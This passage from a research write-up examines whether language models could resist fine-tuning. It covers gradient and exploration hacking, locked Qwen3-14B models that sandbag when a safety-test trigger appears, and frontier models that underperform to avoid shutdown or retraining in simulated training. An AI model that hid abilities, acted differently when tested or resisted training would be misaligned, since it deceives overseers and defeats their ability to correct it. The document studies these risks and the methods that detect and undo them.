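Because of these differences, the strength of the comparison depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. If the developer tries several learning rates and schedules and checks the model's general ability, the sandbagging model faces nearly the same demands as a tamper-resistant one, and the comparison is fairly strong. If the developer does only one fixed run, the comparison is much weaker.

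One commenter on the post cited a conjecture that gradient descent with suitable settings approximates Bayesian learning, in which the right counterevidence can reverse any change. If so, lasting resistance would be hard to achieve in supervised fine-tuning. But the same commenter suggested that a model might use reinforcement learning to install a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Developers who didn't know the trigger would struggle to train the behavior out. Another commenter doubted that every change can be reversed. They compared training with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, to a physical system that loses energy, and argued that such training might settle into a state it can't leave. This commenter thought gradient hacking in supervised fine-tuning was extremely difficult, but suspected that exploration hacking could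 lead to a state that even supervised fine-tuning fails to change.

### Does SpecDef break the argument?

SpecDef appeared about two weeks before the post and contradicts the post's fifth premise as written. It blocks ordinary fine-tuning and leaves the model's answers practically unchanged, so developers can produce weights that are strongly resistant and keep their abilities.

The conclusion may still be right, because a developer applies SpecDef by editing the weights and layers directly, and a model that can act only through its outputs and activations can't do that. But the fifth premise has to be narrowed to the claim that developers have not succeeded when they change the weights only by training. This narrower claim is enough for the argument, because a model's behavior could change the model's weights only through training.

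The resistance is also easy to notice, and it can be reversed. A careful developer who saw a model collapse during fine-tuning would not take this as proof that the model lacks an ability, and could then undo the resistance. A model trying to deceive its developer would need fine-tuning to look as if it had worked. Its training loss would have to fall normally while its answers to new questions stayed poor, as they would if it were only memorizing the training examples.

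Resistant weights of this kind should exist even in a language model without the inserted layers. Rosati and colleagues needed those layers because most activation functions don't let a change of scale pass from one layer to the next. But an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, contains matrices that multiply each other with no activation function between them, so a developer could in principle scale one up and the other down to match. The remaining question is whether training could ever produce such weights.

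### Finding resistant weights and arriving at them

Plain gradient descent would not lead there. Let a and b be two weights that affect the model only through their product, and let G be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. A step at learning rate η changes a by −ηGb and b by −ηGa. Squaring the new values and subtracting gives

a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²G²)(a² − b²)

Two weights that start out equal therefore stay equal, and a gap between them narrows as long as ηG is below 1. SpecDef's rescaling corresponds to a = 10,000 and b = 1/10,000. The formula holds for any value of G, and the data and the model's outputs can change only G. So a model could not create this imbalance by choosing its outputs, however intelligent it was.

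The formula covers only this kind of rescaling under plain gradient descent. It does not apply to Adam, which changes the size of each weight's step. But rescaling a and b in opposite ways leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it still does not lower the loss.

TAR shows that training can reach another kind of resistant weights, though the resistance is weaker. TAR's loss includes the results of simulated fine-tuning, while ordinary training has no such term. A gradient hacker would have to get a similar effect from a loss that rewards something else, while gradient descent updates every weight involved. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore be harder for a model to resist than the comparison with developers implies. The developers' results show roughly how much resistance direct optimization can produce, and a model would have to match that without it.

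### Models that resist reinforcement learning

The evidence that a model could resist reinforcement learning is much stronger. Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform, which they call locking, and then tried to restore their performance by rewarding correct answers. All the locked models were versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights.

The researchers locked some models using reinforcement learning that rewarded poor performance. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, the locked model's performance stayed low for more than 500 steps of training that rewarded correct programs. A model that had only been told to underperform recovered fully within 100 steps. Two other models learned to underperform on WMDP-Bio, one by choosing any wrong answer and the other by always choosing the shortest. When the researchers rewarded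 correct answers, the first model's accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%, while the second's stayed flat.

Other models underperformed only in certain contexts. Jang and colleagues told a larger model to reason about whether a safety team was testing it and to do badly if so. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the resulting reasoning and answers, with that instruction removed. On BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, the trigger was a line of code that loads a framework safety testers commonly use. The model passed about 65% of the tests without the trigger and only about 20% with it. On WMDP-Bio, the trigger was an evaluation tag, and the model hid its ability by searching for vague terms such as "biology studies" instead of the name of a virus.

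| Task | How the model underperformed | Reinforcement learning to restore the ability | Supervised fine-tuning to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, 40 locking steps | Subtle bugs when the trigger appeared | Rose to two or three times its locked level | Recovered in about 80 steps |
| BigCodeBench, 180 locking steps | Subtle bugs when the trigger appeared | Stayed nearly flat | Recovered in about 100 steps |
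| WMDP-Bio with a search tool | Poor searches when the tag appeared | Got worse when the tag appeared | Rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps |

The locked models meet the definition of obstruction because they kept the ability, and one fine-tuning procedure failed to restore performance while another restored it quickly. On the search task, the model improved without the tag and got worse with it during the same run, so the reinforcement learning itself was working.

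This is partly because of how GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, uses rewards. It compares several attempts at the same question, and if they all earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time by mistake will produce at least one right answer in 19% of groups of four and 34% of groups of eight. Larger groups should therefore restore the ability faster, and they did in *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier study by the same team, Braun, Jang and colleagues. With groups of eight, one of the models that chose the shortest answer lost its resistance after about 500 steps.

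Equal rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Jang and colleagues found that a model that followed the shortest-answer rule only 80% of the time resisted better than one that chose wrong answers 95% of the time. At 80%, about 59% of groups of four include at least one attempt that breaks the rule. Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest another reason in a framework from September 2026. A model can pick the shortest answer without knowing any biology, but to choose a wrong answer deliberately, it has to work out the right one, which makes the right answer easier to reveal by mistake.

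Brown and colleagues split the way reinforcement learning removes a behavior into five stages. Training must include inputs that bring the behavior out, the model must sometimes depart from the behavior, the departure must change the reward, the reward must change the weights, and the change must carry over to other inputs. If any stage fails, the behavior can survive, even if the model did nothing to cause the failure. In their experiments, models debated each other and had instructions to underperform on medical questions. The models often failed to underperform, and training corrected them, but the underperformance persisted because improvement had stopped carrying over between medical questions and other questions in either direction. Without the instructions, it carried over in both directions. So a behavior that survives reinforcement learning isn't necessarily evidence that the model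 protected it on purpose.

### What restored the hidden ability

Supervised fine-tuning worked on the locked models because it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. The search model needed only 10 steps on 2,560 examples of proper tool use. For BigCodeBench, Jang and colleagues used only high-quality examples from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family. The locked model recovered its full performance, so the examples didn't have to come from a more capable model.

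Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the small matrices that the locking had trained. As the noise grew, accuracy fell steadily without the trigger but rose at first with it. At high noise levels, accuracy collapsed in both cases. Random changes had found something that a gradient-based search missed, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. Noise across all of a model's weights would probably work less well, since here the locking was confined to a small set of added matrices. Separate language models that read the locked models' reasoning, or only their answers, could also tell them apart from weaker models that were answering as well as they were able to.

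These results fit the argument from tamper resistance, but Jang and colleagues did not design the locking to withstand supervised fine-tuning. The quick recovery shows that resistance to reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee resistance to supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to resist both might do better, at least until a developer changed the procedure.

### What frontier models did when told about their training

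The locked models resisted because researchers trained them to. To see whether models might resist without being trained to, Jang and colleagues gave leading commercial models varying amounts of information about a simulated training run. In the fullest version, the instructions explained the training, encouraged strategic reasoning and supplied a way to underperform. In one setting, the models learned that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. Another model read each model's written reasoning and judged whether that model had underperformed to avoid a training update.

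With full instructions, accuracy dropped by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops mostly show that the models could carry out a strategy given in the prompt. When the prompt told them only that they were in training, they mostly answered honestly, or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons without mentioning training.

The models attempted exploration hacking more often when they found the information themselves, in files they could open while working. Across 12 models, the judge counted exploration hacking in 23.3% of trials with the full set of files, 18.8% with some removed and 17.9% with the fewest. The rate was around 10% in an earlier scenario by Braun and colleagues, in which the models learned that the training served a military purpose. These rates depend on the scenario and on how the judge interpreted the models'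 reasoning, and they measure attempts, not successful resistance to training. Jang and colleagues found that many models reasoned about their training but didn't act on it.

### Where the argument applies

The argument from tamper resistance applies to supervised fine-tuning with good labels, on models about as capable as those of early 2026. One of the post's comments gives an example where this scope is enough. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) relied on supervised fine-tuning to put an upper limit on how well a model could recognize its own writing. This required a reason to rule out gradient hacking, and correct labels for this task are easy to get.

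For many tasks, developers have no correct answers to train on, so they use reinforcement learning, where exploration hacking is possible, or examples from weaker models and easier tasks. The argument would also not apply to a model far more capable than its developers, because the fourth premise would no longer hold.

Reward hacking in coding is a favorable case in this respect, because developers can usually write honest solutions to programming problems and train on them directly, and a model could not avoid that training by limiting what it tries. But the argument is about bringing out a hidden ability, while correcting a model means removing an unwanted tendency. Even without gradient hacking, that tendency can survive under conditions the honest examples don't cover.
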